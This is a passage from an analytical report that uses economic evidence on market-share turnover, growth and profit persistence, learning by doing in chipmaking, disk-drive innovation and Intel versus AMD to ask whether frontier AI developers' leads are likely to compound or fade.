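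He therefore treats the modest excess as an average over many different mechanisms, which might come out differently in another set of industries. The excess is evidence against the view that leaders generally lose their place faster than they would by chance. It does not show that being ahead made companies better, because a company that is simply better for 20 years would produce the same record without any feedback, and only feedback can make a lead compound. Market share also differs from technical capability.

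The Advertising Research Foundation's *key elements of long term market leadership* summarises a study of market leaders in 125 product categories between 1921 and 2010. Depending on the era and type of product, half of the leading brands lost their position within 12 to 52 years, and those that lost it very rarely regained it. Luck alone should produce more comebacks, because two brands are nearly level just after one overtakes the other. The new leaders were probably better in some lasting way or gained something from taking the lead, but we can't tell which from the record of who led.

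### Luck that lasts and luck that fades

In a random walk, a company that gains five points by chance keeps them, and its next gain or loss starts from the new level. The effects of other kinds of luck disappear at the next measurement. *Chance Explanations in the Management Sciences* describes this as the difference between random events that add up and those that average out.

Suppose three AI developers have equally good models, and each test score contains a random error of typically 2 points. On average, the highest of the three scores will be about 1.7 points too high and about 1.7 points above the second. If we test the same models again, with new random errors, the apparent leader will on average have no lead, even though none of the models has changed. Statisticians call this regression to the mean. A value picked out because it was extreme is usually followed by one closer to the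 average.

A measured lead can also shrink on a second test when the models really differ. If half of the variation between developers' scores comes from measurement error, about half of an observed lead should remain on the second test. A lead that comes from an exceptionally good training run could also shrink in later releases, if the developer doesn't know what made the run work and can't repeat it.

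Competition shrinks the real gap between models, as followers copy the leader's methods, hire its staff or work harder because they are behind. To tell this apart from regression to the mean, we need at least three measurements. If test error inflated the top score, the gap will on average shrink between the first and second tests and then stay the same. If followers are catching up, it will keep shrinking between the second and third. Retesting the original models also helps, because competitors can't change the score of a model that already exists.

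Confusing the two would make competition look stronger than it is. Test errors also make nearly equal developers swap places in published rankings when their real order hasn't changed, so any count of lead changes in AI may include some that didn't happen. The same caution applies to the tendency of high profits to fall back towards the average.

Sutton's data contain a weak version of this pattern. On average, companies with small shares gained slightly and companies with large shares lost slightly. When he built that tendency into the simulation, the predicted number of fallen leaders rose from 25.2 to 28.3. The actual number was 18, so fewer leaders fell than predicted, even though large shares tended to shrink slightly.

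## Whether fast growth and high profits last in ordinary companies

A difference in speed can turn into a large lead only if the same company stays faster year after year. Market-share data like Sutton's are poor evidence of whether this happens, because a company can stay first for 20 years without ever growing faster than its rivals. Growth rates are a more direct test, and economists have records of them for many thousands of companies.

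### Gibrat's law

The usual starting point is Gibrat's law, which the French engineer Robert Gibrat proposed in 1931. Under this law, a company's percentage growth does not depend on its size, so a company with 10,000 employees is as likely to grow by 10% next year as one with 100. In the strict form of the law, growth doesn't depend on past growth either, because each company's rate is a new random draw from the same distribution every year.

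In Ord's growth equation, this corresponds to p = 1 with a value of k that changes at random. A large company adds more sales than a small one, but the ratio between their sales is as likely to shrink as to grow. A size advantage would compound only if large companies grew by a higher percentage than small ones. The strict law therefore contradicts the compounding argument's premises about lasting differences in speed and about being ahead.

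Companies drift apart in size even when their growth in one year doesn't predict their growth in the next. For example, two companies might start at the same size, with yearly growth rates that typically differ from a shared average by about 20 percentage points. If each company draws a new rate at random every year, there is an even chance that one will be at least 1.8 times as large as the other after ten years. If each draws a rate once and keeps it, that figure rises to 6.7 times. Over a decade, the gap therefore depends much more on whether growth rates persist than on how much they vary in any one year.

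Researchers have tested the law many times, but their samples and methods differ so much that the results are hard to compare. The economist Alex Coad surveyed research on company growth and concluded that growth is hard to predict and that chance is the main factor. The law is therefore a reasonable first approximation, and the important question here is how far real companies depart from it.

### Runs of fast growth

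Chan, Karceski and Lakonishok (2003), in *The Level and Persistence of Growth Rates*, looked for sustained fast growth in the accounts of US companies listed on the country's three main stock markets between 1951 and 1998, about 2,900 companies in an average year. They define a run as consecutive years in which a company grows faster than that year's median company. Half of all companies beat the median in any one year, so if growth were independent from year to year, 3.1% of companies would beat it five years in a row.

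The table gives the percentage of surviving companies that achieved runs of each length. Operating income here is profit before depreciation, interest and tax. Net income is profit after those costs but before unusual one-off items.

| Measure | All companies, 3 years | All, 5 years | All, 10 years | Technology, 5 years | Technology, 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sales | 16.9% | 6.3% | 0.9% | 8.5% | 1.7% |
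| Operating income | 13.0% | 3.6% | 0.3% | 5.3% | 0.7% |
| Net income | 12.2% | 3.0% | 0.2% | 4.1% | 0.4% |
| Expected by chance | 12.5% | 3.1% | 0.1% | 3.1% | 0.1% |

In an average year, 118 companies had five-year runs in sales growth, about twice the expected 59. For net income, the count was 57, close to the expected 59.

The technology group included makers of computers, software, electrical equipment and drugs, which spend heavily on research and so resemble AI developers more than the average company does. Their sales growth lasted even longer, but only 14 companies sustained above-median growth in net income, compared with the ten expected by chance. Even that small difference may overstate persistence, because Chan and colleagues compared technology companies with the median of all companies, including slow-growing utilities.

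A company's past sales growth also helped to predict its future sales growth. Among companies whose sales growth had beaten the median for three years in a row, 59% of the survivors beat it again the next year. After five such years, 63% did. For net income growth, the shares were 48% and 52%, close to the 50% expected by chance.

The rise from 59% to 63% as runs get longer suggests that a few companies grow faster for lasting reasons, and that these companies are more common among those with long runs. If one good year only made the next more likely, the odds of another would be the same after a long run as after a short one. Part of the rise could also come from weak companies dropping out of the data, or from whole industries growing faster than the rest.

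This degree of persistence adds little to a lead. In the earlier example, one AI developer gained 1.4 points on its rival every year and was seven points ahead after five years. If the faster developer in any year instead had only a 60% chance of being faster the next year, and its rival otherwise gained the 1.4 points, a developer that started with a fast year could expect to be less than 1.8 points ahead after five years. With a 50% chance, it could expect to be 1.4 points ahead.

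### Why sales growth lasts longer than profit growth

Chan and colleagues give several reasons why sales keep growing. Shifts in customer demand tend to last, and a company can open shops, enter new markets or improve its products for years. It can also increase sales by cutting prices or offering easier credit. Some managers want a bigger company whether or not it earns more. Many of these methods reduce the profit on each sale, so they keep sales growing but not profits. In the extreme case, the internet companies of the late 1990s had rapidly rising sales and mounting losses.

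Profit is also a small difference between two large numbers. A company with sales of $100 million and costs of $90 million makes $10 million. If sales grow by 10% and costs by 9%, profit rises by 19%. With the same sales growth but a 12% rise in costs, profit falls by 8%. An unusually bad year also makes the next year's growth look very high. The profit tests may therefore miss some real persistence among companies whose underlying businesses keep improving.

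Sloan and Wang (2023), in *Predictable EPS growth and the performance of value investing*, found that growth in earnings per share returned to the average more slowly than earlier work had suggested. They used a more recent period and recurring earnings, which exclude one-off gains and losses. Their forecasting model explained about 25% of the variation in companies' growth over five years, compared with about 3% for the equivalent model in Chan and colleagues.

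Much of that improvement comes from stock analysts' forecasts for each of the next few years. An analyst may know that a company has a new product coming or is recovering from poor results, so growth can be predictable even if fast-growing companies don't keep growing fast. Sloan and Wang have still weakened the claim that profit growth is pure luck, though three quarters of the variation remains unexplained.

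### New companies and old ones

Companies on a stock market are larger and older than most. Daunfeldt and Halvarsson (2012) included small companies in a study of Sweden, using 432,689 observations from 1997 to 2008, and found even less persistence. The companies with the highest growth had mostly been declining over the previous three years, and very few of these "one-hit wonders", as Daunfeldt and Halvarsson call them, repeated their performance. One possible reason for the difference from the American results is that a single large order can double a small company's sales, which fall back when the order is complete.

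However, whether fast growth lasts depends on a company's age. *Bursting into life* (Coad, Daunfeldt and Halvarsson, 2018) examined all of Sweden's limited liability companies from 1998 to 2008. In new companies, fast sales growth in one period tended to be followed by fast growth in the next. This pattern quickly reversed as companies got older, so that slow growth tended to follow fast growth.

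OpenAI was founded in 2015 and Anthropic in 2021, so both are young by the standards of the American data, while Google DeepMind belongs to a much older company. The Swedish results give some reason to expect some persistence in young developers' growth, but also a reason not to project it far into the future. Apart from being young, though, a typical new Swedish company has little in common with a company that spends billions of dollars on computing.

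### How quickly high profits fade

A company can keep an advantage without growing faster than its rivals. If it earns 20% on its assets every year while they earn 10%, its profits don't grow unusually fast, but it always has more money to invest. Whether high profits last is therefore a separate question from whether profit growth lasts. It is also more relevant to whether a lead reinforces itself, because profits can pay for the next advance.

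Economists usually study this by measuring how far a company's profit rate is above or below a norm for the whole economy. Call this excess x. In the standard model, each year's excess depends on the previous year's:

x(this year) = α + λ · x(last year) + a random shock

The number λ is the fraction of the excess that carries over from one year to the next. If α is zero, the excess shrinks towards zero, halving every log(0.5)/log(λ) years. If α is positive, the excess settles at α/(1 − λ). The equation is the earlier one for the gap between two developers, in yearly steps and with luck added. The constant α corresponds to the rate advantage, and 1 − λ to catch-up minus feedback.

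In *Forecasting Profitability and Earnings* (2000), Fama and French estimated that profitability moves about 38% of the way back to its mean each year, so λ is about 0.62. Their sample averaged 2,304 companies a year from 1964 to 1995, according to a summary by Steve LeCompte of the research site CXO Advisory. At that rate, a company whose profitability was ten percentage points above the mean would be 6.2 points above it after one year, 3.8 after two and 0.9 after five. The gap would halve about every 17 months.

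Fama and French also found that profits return to the mean faster when they are below it, and faster the further they are from it in either direction. Very high profits are therefore among the fastest to fall, although they should be the slowest if high profits led to further profits strongly enough to compound. Some of this is probably statistical regression to the mean, since a windfall or a write-off affects only one year's profits.

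Even when high profits decline quickly on average, some companies can stay permanently ahead. The economist Dennis Mueller's book *Profits in the Long Run* covers the 1,000 largest US manufacturers of 1950 and 1972 and shows lasting differences in profitability between them. The companies with persistently high profits had large market shares and sold products that customers could tell apart from their rivals'. One chapter, *The persistence of market power*, lists companies whose projected long-run profits were at least 50% above the average.

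Gschwandtner (2004), in *Evolution of Profit Persistence in the US*, extended Mueller's method to four overlapping periods, with 88 to 137 manufacturers in each. Gschwandtner sorted the companies into thirds by their average profit in the first three years, then estimated the level each company's profit was heading towards. The table shows the average of these estimates for the top and bottom thirds, as a percentage above or below the norm. A company 100% below the norm makes no profit, and one further below it makes a loss.

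| Period | Top third at start | Top third in the long run | Bottom third at start | Bottom third in the long run | Average λ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1950–72 | +39% | +15% | −41% | −34% | 0.22 |
| 1960–80 | +73% | +42% | −137% | −39% | 0.18 |
| 1970–90 | +95% | +43% | −233% | −61% | 0.02 |
| 1980–99 | +106% | +70% | −165% | −84% | 0.04 |

The most profitable companies lost part of their advantage in every period, as we should expect of any group picked for its high profits, but they kept roughly two fifths to two thirds of it. The order of the three groups never changed.

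These values of λ are far below the 0.62 that follows from Fama and French's estimate. Gschwandtner let every company return to its own long-run level, so a permanently high profit counts as part of α and does not make the decline look slow. This probably explains some of the difference. On this reading, temporary gains disappear almost at once, while a fixed difference in profit between companies lasts. The gap model predicts a fixed difference, which does not compound, when catch-up is stronger than feedback.

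However, the way the samples were selected made this result almost inevitable. Gschwandtner kept only companies whose profits fluctuated around a stable level, which would have excluded any company whose profits kept rising relative to other companies' profits.

Leaving out failed companies does not fully explain the persistence of profits. *Profit persistence in the 'very' long run* (Gschwandtner, 2005) compared 85 companies that survived from 1950 to 1999 with 72 that disappeared. Profits moved back to normal more readily in the companies that disappeared, but some excess persisted in both groups. *Evolution of the largest US corporations 1950-2000* follows the 500 largest companies of 1950 and several later samples. In every sample, the profits of at least 22.86% of companies never converged on the norm, including companies whose profits stayed low.

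### How rare lasting superiority is

Keeping part of an advantage is much more common than staying exceptional. *Sustained competitive advantage* (Wiggins and Ruefli, 2002) studied 6,772 companies in 40 industries over 25 years. Very few achieved superior economic performance, and it very rarely lasted long. A company with a permanent but modest advantage could pass Gschwandtner's test but not Wiggins and Ruefli's, which required superior performance.

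At the optimistic end, the business school INSEAD's *Why some companies are more profitable for years longer than their competitors* (2018) describes a model that the strategy researcher Wibbens fitted to three decades of data on 4,000 US companies. Wibbens included what he called higher-order resources, which help a company build and use its other resources. Examples are skill in planning, acquisitions or innovation. With these in the model, a competitive advantage lasted 18 years on average, compared with an earlier consensus of about five. Higher-order resources resemble the lasting ability to improve faster on which the compounding argument depends. But they are often intangible and hard to observe, so the 18-year estimate depends on how well the model describes them.

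Hirsch (2018), in *Successful in the Long Run*, combined the results of 36 papers on the persistence of profits. He described the overall persistence as "mediocre" and found that it varied with the country, the period and the statistical method. He also found publication bias in favour of results that show persistence, so the typical published estimate is probably too high, although the bias doesn't explain all of the persistence.

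Studies of profits provide more evidence that leads last than studies of growth do. A minority of companies stay more profitable than others for decades, but there is little sign that their advantage keeps widening.

### Whether leaders have become harder to displace

Most of these data end before 2000, and the economy may have changed since. *Declining Industrial Disruption* (Bessen, Denk and colleagues, 2021) measured how likely a company among its industry's four largest by sales was to be out of that group four years later. That likelihood has fallen since 2000. Turnover had been rising until then, according to Kevin Michel's summary of the research for the innovation organisation SSTI. Among the 100 largest companies, it then fell to lows last seen in the 1970s.

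Bessen and colleagues compared the top companies with the second tier on several possible causes. The gaps in acquisitions, economies of scale, research spending and lobbying did not change at the right time. The gap in spending on software that companies develop for their own use did change at the right time, and it grew very large. Walmart and Amazon, for example, used such software, which rivals can't buy, to manage stock and deliver faster.

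Bessen and colleagues think the software caused most of the decline in turnover. Causation could also run the other way, because a company that expects to stay on top has more reason to pay for expensive software. If Bessen and colleagues are right, their finding is the best evidence from ordinary business that leaders can gain from something followers cannot easily copy. Frontier developers' internal AI models are also software that followers cannot easily copy.

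Bessen and colleagues found that larger markups, the amounts by which prices exceed costs, were associated with more displacement of leading firms. One explanation is that high profits attract challengers.

Other economists have studied superstar firms, the few companies that take a growing share of their industry's sales. De Ridder (2019) cites evidence that markups and the output share of the largest companies have risen. Like Bessen and colleagues, he attributes the change to software and other intangible inputs, which he argues discourage new companies from entering. A growing share for the largest companies doesn't by itself show that any of them is more likely to keep its position. The top four companies' share of an industry's sales could rise from 40% to 60% even if the top four were different companies each decade.

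Frank and Gao (2025), in *The Changing Structure of Corporate Profits*, tested that distinction on US listed companies from 1971 to 2022. The top fifth of companies became larger and more profitable relative to the median, but about 30% of them still dropped out of the top fifth within five years, as in earlier decades. High profits were much less persistent than large size. Frank and Gao attribute the growing advantage of large companies mainly to lower running costs and falling interest rates, and they reject the idea that these companies have become entrenched. But they found that the number of companies entering the stock market has fallen sharply since 2000.

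The two results can both be true. The top fifth of all listed companies contains hundreds of firms, so a company could slip from second to sixth in its industry and stay in Frank and Gao's top group, while Bessen and colleagues would count it as displaced. The measure Bessen and colleagues use is closer to frontier AI, where a handful of companies compete for first place, but it ranks companies by sales. *Schumpeter's ghost* (Wiggins and Ruefli, 2005) had earlier found the opposite trend, concluding from two large samples that competitive advantage had become significantly harder to sustain. Together with the rise in turnover before 2000, this suggests that how long leaders last varies between eras, and that technology can lengthen or shorten their leads.

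In *Mega Firms and New Technological Trajectories in the U.S.*, Braguinsky, Choi and colleagues (2025) counted patents that combine technological components in new ways. The share of these patents that came from the very largest companies fell until about 2000 and has since rebounded sharply. The knowledge in the largest companies' novel patents has also spread more, relative to that in other companies' novel patents. Leaders may therefore be inventing more while giving followers more to learn from, which would strengthen both the feedback that extends leads and the catch-up that erodes them.

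*Measuring Creative Destruction* (Kakhbod, Kogan and colleagues, 2026) compares the technology that companies describe in their annual reports with other companies' patents. A close match can mean that someone else has improved on a company's product or production methods. Companies more exposed to such inventions had significant declines in profits, revenue, employment and capital. Rivals' inventions evidently still harm companies, but the study doesn't show whether they displace industry leaders less often than they once did.

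### Applying this to AI developers

A study of long runs can include only companies that lasted long enough to have one. Chan and colleagues' sample had 2,900 companies in an average year, of which 1,265 were still in it ten years later. Among technology companies, 5.2% of those that survived ten years had five-year runs in net income growth, compared with 3.2% of those that lasted at least five years but not ten, which is almost exactly what chance predicts.

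The list of frontier AI developers has the same problem in a stronger form, because it includes only companies whose past progress was exceptional. The list is also short. If chance alone determined which five of ten developers beat the median each year, there would be about an 82% probability that at least one would do so three years running and appear to have a lasting advantage.

Yearly accounts are also too coarse for AI. Frontier developers release several models a year, and a lead that opens in March and closes in June would hardly show up in annual figures. It is unclear how to convert the rate at which leads fade in ordinary industries into a rate for AI. A half-life of 17 months reflects how long rivals in ordinary industries take to build factories, design products and win customers. If rivals in AI mainly need to train another model, a lead could disappear much sooner.

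Profits are an especially awkward measure for companies that lose money on purpose. In an average year, 29% of the companies in Chan and colleagues' data had negative net income, which made percentage growth in their income meaningless. The researchers had to give these companies substitute growth rates, based on the change in their income relative to their share price. OpenAI and Anthropic have spent more than they earned for most of their existence, largely to build better models, so a bigger loss could mean that a developer is falling behind or that it has just paid for its next advance.

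Sales avoid that problem, and an AI developer's revenue may well keep growing rapidly for some time, although a company can lead in revenue without having the best model. Chan and colleagues also measured growth per share, so that expansion paid for by issuing new shares would not look like improvement to an investor. That is sensible for investors, but it could understate the progress of an AI developer that sells shares to pay for compute.

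Capability and profit can move in opposite directions. If two developers were equally far ahead of the rest, they could compete so hard on price that neither earned much, even though their technical lead stayed the same. A developer could also stay profitable after losing its technical lead if it had the large market share and distinctive products that Mueller found in his most profitable companies. Growth and profit records therefore show how often commercial advantages last, but determining whether the same company keeps making the best product requires histories of the technology itself.

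## Leadership in computer chips and disk drives

Chipmakers introduce a new generation of products every few years, and outsiders can check which company was first and how well its chips perform, so the industry's history shows how long both technical and commercial leads last. Economists have long expected chipmakers to improve with practice, which should make it easiest for the company that makes the most chips to stay ahead. The industry's history is also a direct test of that feedback.

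A chip is a small piece of silicon containing thousands to billions of tiny switches called transistors. Memory chips store data, while logic chips, such as the processor in a laptop, do calculations. Both kinds have improved mainly because manufacturers have learned to make transistors smaller.

### Memory chips

Intel introduced the first commercially successful DRAM chip in 1970. DRAM (dynamic random access memory) holds the data a computer is currently using. Each generation is named for its capacity, so a 4K chip stores about 4,000 bits. The 16K, 64K and 256K chips that followed each stored four times as much as the one before. In 1974 Intel had more than 80% of the market because it had started early and few other companies could make the chips in volume.

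Other American companies soon took much of that share, and in the late 1970s Japanese companies such as NEC, Hitachi and Fujitsu entered the market. American factories couldn't meet the demand for 16K chips, and Japanese companies won about 40% of those sales. They had about 70% of 64K sales by the end of 1981, and in the second half of the 1980s they made roughly three quarters of the world's DRAM. Intel, by then down to a few per cent, left the business in 1985, 11 years after it had held a near-monopoly. The Japanese companies overtook the American industry more quickly, within two chip generations, or about four years.

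Japanese chipmakers had some help from the state. According to Irwin and Klenow's *Learning-by-Doing Spillovers in the Semiconductor Industry* (1994), NTT, then Japan's government-owned telephone company, passed its designs and production technology for 64K and 256K chips to other Japanese companies at little cost.

The Japanese lead lasted about a decade. Samsung, of South Korea, started making DRAM in 1983 with a design licensed from the American company Micron. In 1986 the United States pressed Japan into an agreement under which the Japanese government encouraged its chipmakers to produce less. Irwin and Klenow estimate that this had about the same effect on 64K and 256K chips as a 25% rise in Japanese companies' costs. The agreement left Korean companies free to expand, and Samsung kept building factories during downturns, when its Japanese rivals held back. Demand was also moving from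 extremely reliable memory for mainframe computers to cheap memory for personal computers. Samsung became the largest DRAM maker in 1992. Elpida, the last large Japanese producer, went bankrupt in 2012.

The lead in DRAM had changed hands twice in about 15 years, but Samsung then kept it for more than 30. Early in 2025 another Korean company, SK hynix, passed Samsung with about 36% of DRAM revenue against Samsung's 34%, because SK hynix was ahead in the stacked memory that AI chips use.

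### How Intel lost its manufacturing lead

After leaving memory, Intel concentrated on processors for personal computers, and for many years it had the best manufacturing process in the world. Chipmakers label each generation of process in nanometres, although the labels no longer match any dimension of the transistor. In 2012 Intel began selling processors made on its 22-nanometre process, with a new kind of transistor that wastes less power. Samsung and the Taiwanese company TSMC did not sell chips with comparable transistors until 2015, so Intel was about three years ahead. Most of the world's personal computers used Intel's processors, and the profits paid to develop its next process.

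Then smartphones created a second large market for advanced chips, and Intel had almost no part in it. TSMC, which Morris Chang founded in 1987, makes chips only to other companies' designs. Apple moved production of its phone chips to TSMC in 2014, which gave TSMC a very large order for each new process. Intel, meanwhile, tried to fit 2.7 times as many transistors into the same area in a single generation, its 10-nanometre process. It planned to begin production in 2016 but didn't make the chips in volume until 2019.

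TSMC's roughly equivalent 7-nanometre process was already in new phones in 2018. In 2020 TSMC moved to 5 nanometres, and Intel announced that its next process would also be late. In about six years, Intel had gone from three years ahead to behind. AMD, its main competitor in processors, had given up its factories in 2009. AMD began using TSMC's process in 2019, which gave it better manufacturing than Intel's without having to develop it. Intel still sold most of the processors in personal computers.

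### TSMC's lead

TSMC has led for about eight years. Its share of worldwide revenue from contract chipmaking rose from just over half in 2020 to about 70% in 2025, while Samsung's fell from about 17% to about 7%. TSMC also makes nearly all of the most advanced chips that AI developers depend on.

Launch dates are a poor guide to how many of a company's chips work or what they cost. In 2022 Samsung started 3-nanometre production about half a year before TSMC, but it still lost customers because too many of its chips were defective. More recent launches by TSMC, Samsung and Intel were close together. TSMC started volume production of 2-nanometre chips late in 2025, Samsung announced its first 2-nanometre phone chip that December, and laptops with processors made using Intel's competing 18A process went on sale in January 2026. At the start of 2026, though, Intel was using 18A mainly for its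 own products, and the US government had bought about a tenth of the company to support it. Samsung's main success was a $16.5 billion contract to make AI chips for Tesla.

Both companies need orders as much as technology. Bown and Wang (2024) put the cost of a new chip factory at about $20 billion, and TSMC planned to invest more than $50 billion in 2026 alone. A company that can't fill one factory will struggle to pay for the next. It also misses the chance to practise manufacturing. Employ America, a policy research group, argues that companies improve a manufacturing process through hands-on work, which requires them to keep building new production lines.

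### Why practice should make leads compound

According to Irwin and Klenow, as many as 90% of the chips a factory makes can be defective when it starts producing a new design, but fewer than 10% after enough production. The proportion of chips that work is called the yield. In 1982, problems with yield accounted for about 80% of the cost of a 64K chip. Engineers raise the yield by tracing defects and adjusting the process from one production run to the next. Economists call the resulting fall in cost "learning by doing".

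They usually assume that cost falls by a fixed percentage every time a company's experience doubles. If that percentage, the learning rate, is 20%, then

cost = v × E^(−0.32)

where E is experience, measured in chips made so far, and v is a constant. A company that has made four times as many chips as its rival has doubled its experience twice more, so its costs are 36% lower. It can charge less and win more orders, and those orders give it still more experience. In the earlier model of the gap between two developers, this is feedback from being ahead.

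However, the formula makes it easier for a follower to catch up. Going from one million chips to two million cuts the cost per chip by the same percentage as going from 100 million to 200 million. Suppose two companies each make 10 million chips a year, and one starts a year before the other. When the follower has made 10 million, the leader has made 20 million and its cost per chip is 20% lower. Four years later, the follower has made 50 million and the leader 60 million, and the leader's cost per chip is less than 6% lower. The benefit of starting early shrinks unless the leader uses it to outsell its rival.

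*Process Innovation and Learning by Doing in Semiconductor Manufacturing* attributes the fall in costs to deliberate work on yields rather than to production volume itself. It also finds that companies lose some of what they learned while developing a process when they transfer it, because that knowledge was specific to the place where they developed it.

### What memory makers learned from their own chips and from their rivals'

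Irwin and Klenow measured how much of this learning stayed inside a company. They had quarterly sales for 32 DRAM makers from 1974 to 1992, covering seven generations from 4K to 16M. They had no data on each company's costs, so they inferred them from market prices and market shares, assuming that companies compete by choosing how much to produce. They defined experience as

E = own output + α × (output of other companies in the same country) + γ × (output of companies abroad)

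Companies learn only from their own production if α and γ are zero, and as much from a rival's chip as from their own if both are one. The estimates averaged 0.28 for α and 0.32 for γ, with a learning rate of about 20%. A company therefore learned about three times as much from making a chip itself as from a rival making one, and it made little difference whether the rival was foreign. Irwin and Klenow also found that Japanese companies learned no faster than others, so faster learning doesn't explain how they overtook the Americans.

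A typical company still learned more in total from its rivals than from its own production, because the rest of the world had usually made more than three times as many chips as it had. Suppose a leader has made 40 million chips, a follower 10 million and everyone else 50 million. With α and γ both at 0.3, the leader's experience is equivalent to 58 million chips and the follower's to 37 million. The leader's costs are then just under 14% lower than the follower's, compared with 36% lower if companies learned only from their own production.

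These estimates depend on uncertain assumptions. If buyers responded less strongly to price than Irwin and Klenow assumed, a company would learn about five times as much from its own chips as from a rival's. When Irwin and Klenow allowed costs to fall over time for reasons other than experience, the average learning rate was still 18%, but learning almost disappeared in the 1M generation. They also couldn't tell how knowledge moved between companies. *Industrial policy in the global semiconductor sector* (Goldberg, Juhász and colleagues, 2026) suggests that customers and suppliers carry it when they work with several chipmakers. Goldberg and colleagues add that companies can restrict access to their best technology, so followers can't count on learning this way.

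### Why each generation reopened the race

In the 1980s many American officials feared that Japan's success in one generation of memory chips would make it unbeatable in the next. That would be likely if experience with one generation also lowered the cost of making its successor. Irwin and Klenow tested whether it did by counting each previous-generation chip as some fraction of a new one. The last column of the table applies their estimates to the example above, in which the leader had made 30 million more chips than the follower.

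| New generation | Value of one chip of the previous generation | Value of a 30-million-chip lead |
|---|---|---|
| 16K | 0.36 | 11 million chips |
| 16K, 5-volt version | 0 | none |
| 64K | 0.31, but too uncertain to distinguish from 0 | 9 million, equally uncertain |
| 256K | 0 | none |
| 1M | 0.13 | 4 million chips |
| 4M | 0 | none |
| 16M | 0 | none |

In most generations, then, the old leader had no measurable cost advantage from experience when it began making the new chip. A rival that started production a few months earlier could have lower costs than a company that had led the previous generation for years. Seven companies entered the market and five left between the 16K and 64K generations, and four entered and three left before the 256K generation. Each generation lasted three to five years, so a lead based only on production experience could compound for about that long before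 it largely disappeared.

But four of the 32 companies (NEC, Hitachi, Fujitsu and Texas Instruments) sold all seven generations, and Samsung's long lead began just as the data end. The study measured only whether production experience carried over, but a company also keeps its cash, research staff and customers when a new generation arrives. Irwin and Klenow gave each company its own constant level of cost in every generation, so a lasting advantage in research would appear in that constant and not in their estimates of learning. Their results are strong evidence that practice alone did not make leads permanent, but they can't rule out that something else did.

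### Whether leaders or challengers have more reason to invest

Investment might decide who wins the next generation if experience doesn't. Economists disagree about whether the leader or a challenger has more to gain from a new product.

Suppose a leader earns $10 billion a year from its existing product and could earn $12 billion by introducing a better one. If a challenger introduced the better product instead, the challenger would earn $5 billion and the leader's profit would fall to $4 billion.

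In 1962 the economist Kenneth Arrow pointed out that a leader with no challenger to fear gains only the difference between its new profit and its old one, because most of the new product's sales replace sales it already had. In this example the leader gains $2 billion. The challenger has no sales to lose and gains the full $5 billion, so it should be willing to invest more. This is called the replacement effect, or cannibalisation.

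Twenty years later, Richard Gilbert and David Newbery considered a leader that expects the challenger to introduce the product if it doesn't do so itself. The leader would now earn $12 billion if it introduces the product and $4 billion if the challenger does, so the product is worth $8 billion to the leader. It is still worth only $5 billion to the challenger, so the leader should invest more. Economists call the leader's motive pre-emption. It is stronger than the challenger's motive whenever one company alone would earn more than two competing companies would earn together, which is usually the case because competition lowers prices.

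Pre-emption is close to the strongest form of the compounding argument. *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races* describes models, including Gilbert and Newbery's, in which an arbitrarily small advantage is enough for a leader to keep its rival out. In other models, a company's chance of a discovery depends only on its current spending and not on its past research, so no company can pull ahead. Which kind fits an industry depends on how much past work helps with the next advance, as it did for memory makers.

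Pre-emption also works only if the leader can block the challenger by moving first. A patent might do this, but Salant (1982) showed in *Comment on Gilbert and Newbery's "Preemptive patenting and the persistence of monopoly"* that if companies can sell their patents, the company that is best at research wins the race, even if it is the challenger. And if several companies can each develop their own version of a product, the leader can't keep them all out by being first.

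### Disk drive makers and the smaller disk

Disk drives are a good test of the two motives because their makers repeatedly had to decide whether to move to a smaller disk. Hard disk drives store data on spinning disks, which shrank from 14 inches to 8, 5.25, 3.5 and 2.5 inches between the 1970s and the 1990s. Only about half of the established companies ever moved to the next size, and those that did were about two years later than the newcomers.

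The best-known explanation comes from the business scholar Clayton Christensen, who called the problem the innovator's dilemma. His paper *Rigid Disk Drive Industry* argues that leading companies worked hard on the technology their biggest customers wanted and ignored new markets for smaller drives. New companies served those markets, improved their drives quickly and then took the leaders' customers too.

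Igami (2017), in *Estimating the Innovator's Dilemma*, tested whether ordinary financial incentives could explain the delay. He studied the move from 5.25-inch to 3.5-inch drives, which competed directly for use in desktop computers, using records of drive makers from 1981 to 1998. He used prices and sales to estimate how much the new drives took sales from the old ones, and how much profit each company would make with different numbers of competitors. He then built a model in which companies look ahead and decide each year whether to stay, leave or introduce the new drive. He estimated the cost of introducing it by finding the values that best reproduced the companies' actual decisions.

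Cannibalisation explained at least 57% of the gap between established companies and newcomers in introducing the new drive. Established companies delayed even though they could introduce it more cheaply and had a strong motive to pre-empt their rivals.

An earlier version of the paper, Igami (2013), has slightly different estimates but shows how the forces combined. It measures the gap between the percentages of newcomers and established companies that had introduced the new drive, averaged over the first half of the period. In the model, this gap was 10.3 percentage points. When Igami removed cannibalisation by treating each established company's old and new businesses as separate firms, the gap fell to 5.3 points. It rose to 16.5 points without pre-emption, and to 51.7 points without the established companies' cost advantage.

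Established companies' chance of introducing the new drive reached 37% a year shortly before 1988, when demand was about to grow rapidly, and then dropped to 1%. By then about a dozen companies were making the new drive, and it was no longer worthwhile for another to start. Pre-emption therefore led some established companies to move early and those that were late to give up, but none of them could keep the others out.

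The newcomers' cost figure includes the cost of setting up a business, much of which they could recover by selling it, so they may have been just as good at developing the drive itself. The result for cannibalisation is more convincing than the cost comparison because it rests on how closely the two drives competed for the same customers.

The industry later became less open. Igami and Uetake (2016) studied the 20 years to 2015, during which the number of disk drive makers fell from about a dozen to three.

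### Intel and AMD

Intel and AMD are a different case because only two companies mattered and each could copy much of what the other did. In *Does AMD Spur Intel to Innovate More?*, Goettler and Gordon (2011) studied the two companies from 1993 to 2004, when they sold about 95% of the processors for personal computers. Goettler and Gordon measured quality by speed-test scores, which makes their study unusually close to a comparison of AI developers on benchmarks.

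AMD spent 20% of its revenue on research and Intel spent 11%, but AMD was so much smaller that its research budget was only about a quarter of Intel's. AMD still improved its best processor slightly faster, by an average of 11% every three months against Intel's 10.2%. Intel was well ahead in the mid-1990s, AMD narrowed the gap in 1997, and the two were level by the middle of 2000. AMD sometimes had the faster processor after that, but its market share during those periods never rose above 22%. Goettler and Gordon's model explains this only if buyers would pay $194 more for an Intel processor than for an equally fast one from AMD.

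In the model, quality improves in steps of 20%. Every three months a company may move up one step, and spending more on research improves its chances. Research is more productive for a company that is behind, because it can learn from the leader. Goettler and Gordon chose the strength of this effect, along with six other numbers, so that the model would reproduce the companies' actual prices, sales, research spending and progress. They estimated that a company one step behind gets almost four times as much from each dollar of research as it would at the front, and a company four steps behind gets almost eight times as much. In the gap model's terms, this is very strong catch-up, and it allows a company with a quarter of the leader's budget to stay close.

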